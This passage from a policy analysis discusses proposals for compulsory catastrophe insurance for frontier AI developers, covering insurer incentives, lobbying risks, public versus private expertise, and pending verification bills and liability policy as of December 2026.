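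Trout argues more modestly that an insurer can refuse cover to a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, such as protection against hidden instructions in the text an agent reads, without knowing how much the safeguard lowers the risk. It can also base premiums on easily checked facts, such as how widely a company deploys its models. A premium based on scale would not reward careful work, but it would make rapid expansion more expensive, and Trout thinks competition pushes developers to deploy too fast. This seems right, but it supports compulsory insurance only as a charge on scale and a way to set minimum safeguards. It does not show that insurers would find the best level of safety.

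### Lobbying and the state's own expertise

Once insurers had to cover AI developers, they would have a reason to lobby against wider liability, because limiting liability would reduce claims just as better testing would. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side and that courts sometimes award more when a defendant is insured. He also cites a study of American limits on lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. These replies do not address a market with a single insurer and five very rich customers. Companies that sell insurance also stand to gain from the mandate itself, and AIUC's staff are among its leading advocates.

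Another worry is that private inspectors would leave the government with no experts of its own. Trout accepts the concern but says private and public rules can support each other, and that insurers sometimes develop safeguards that governments later require, as with airbags. The threat of regulation can also keep private inspectors strict. Weil considers it an advantage that the government would need to check only solvency and conduct. Such a limited role could be dangerous for catastrophic risks, because the government would pay for the largest losses and would have to decide, perhaps within days, whether to stop a model.

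A partial remedy is Carpenter's proposed exercise, modelled on the terrorism programme, in which insurers would estimate their losses in hypothetical AI disasters. It would build some expertise in government and among insurers.

### Bills and offers by December 2026

No law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes appears to have passed by December 2026, and the mutual, the bonds and the backstop seem to remain proposals. Some industry officials have asked for a federal backstop, according to Hindustan Times. The AI cover that insurers publicly advertise is still limited to about $50 million.

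Verification has moved faster because it requires less of insurers. Connecticut has a law, the FRONTIER Act is before the House, and Virginia has told a commission to study private verifiers. Weil says an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could tie its verifiers to insurance, but Congress may not pass either federal bill soon. In October, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* described the competing proposals as unlikely to advance in the near term. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. The draft would apply only to companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

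The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sacks both think existing law would work better than new rules. Liability gives developers something to insure, so this policy could help the insurance proposals. But few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or how courts should divide blame between the company that built a model and the one that used it. An insurer asked for $2 billion of cover would have to guess both how courts will rule and how dangerous the model is.
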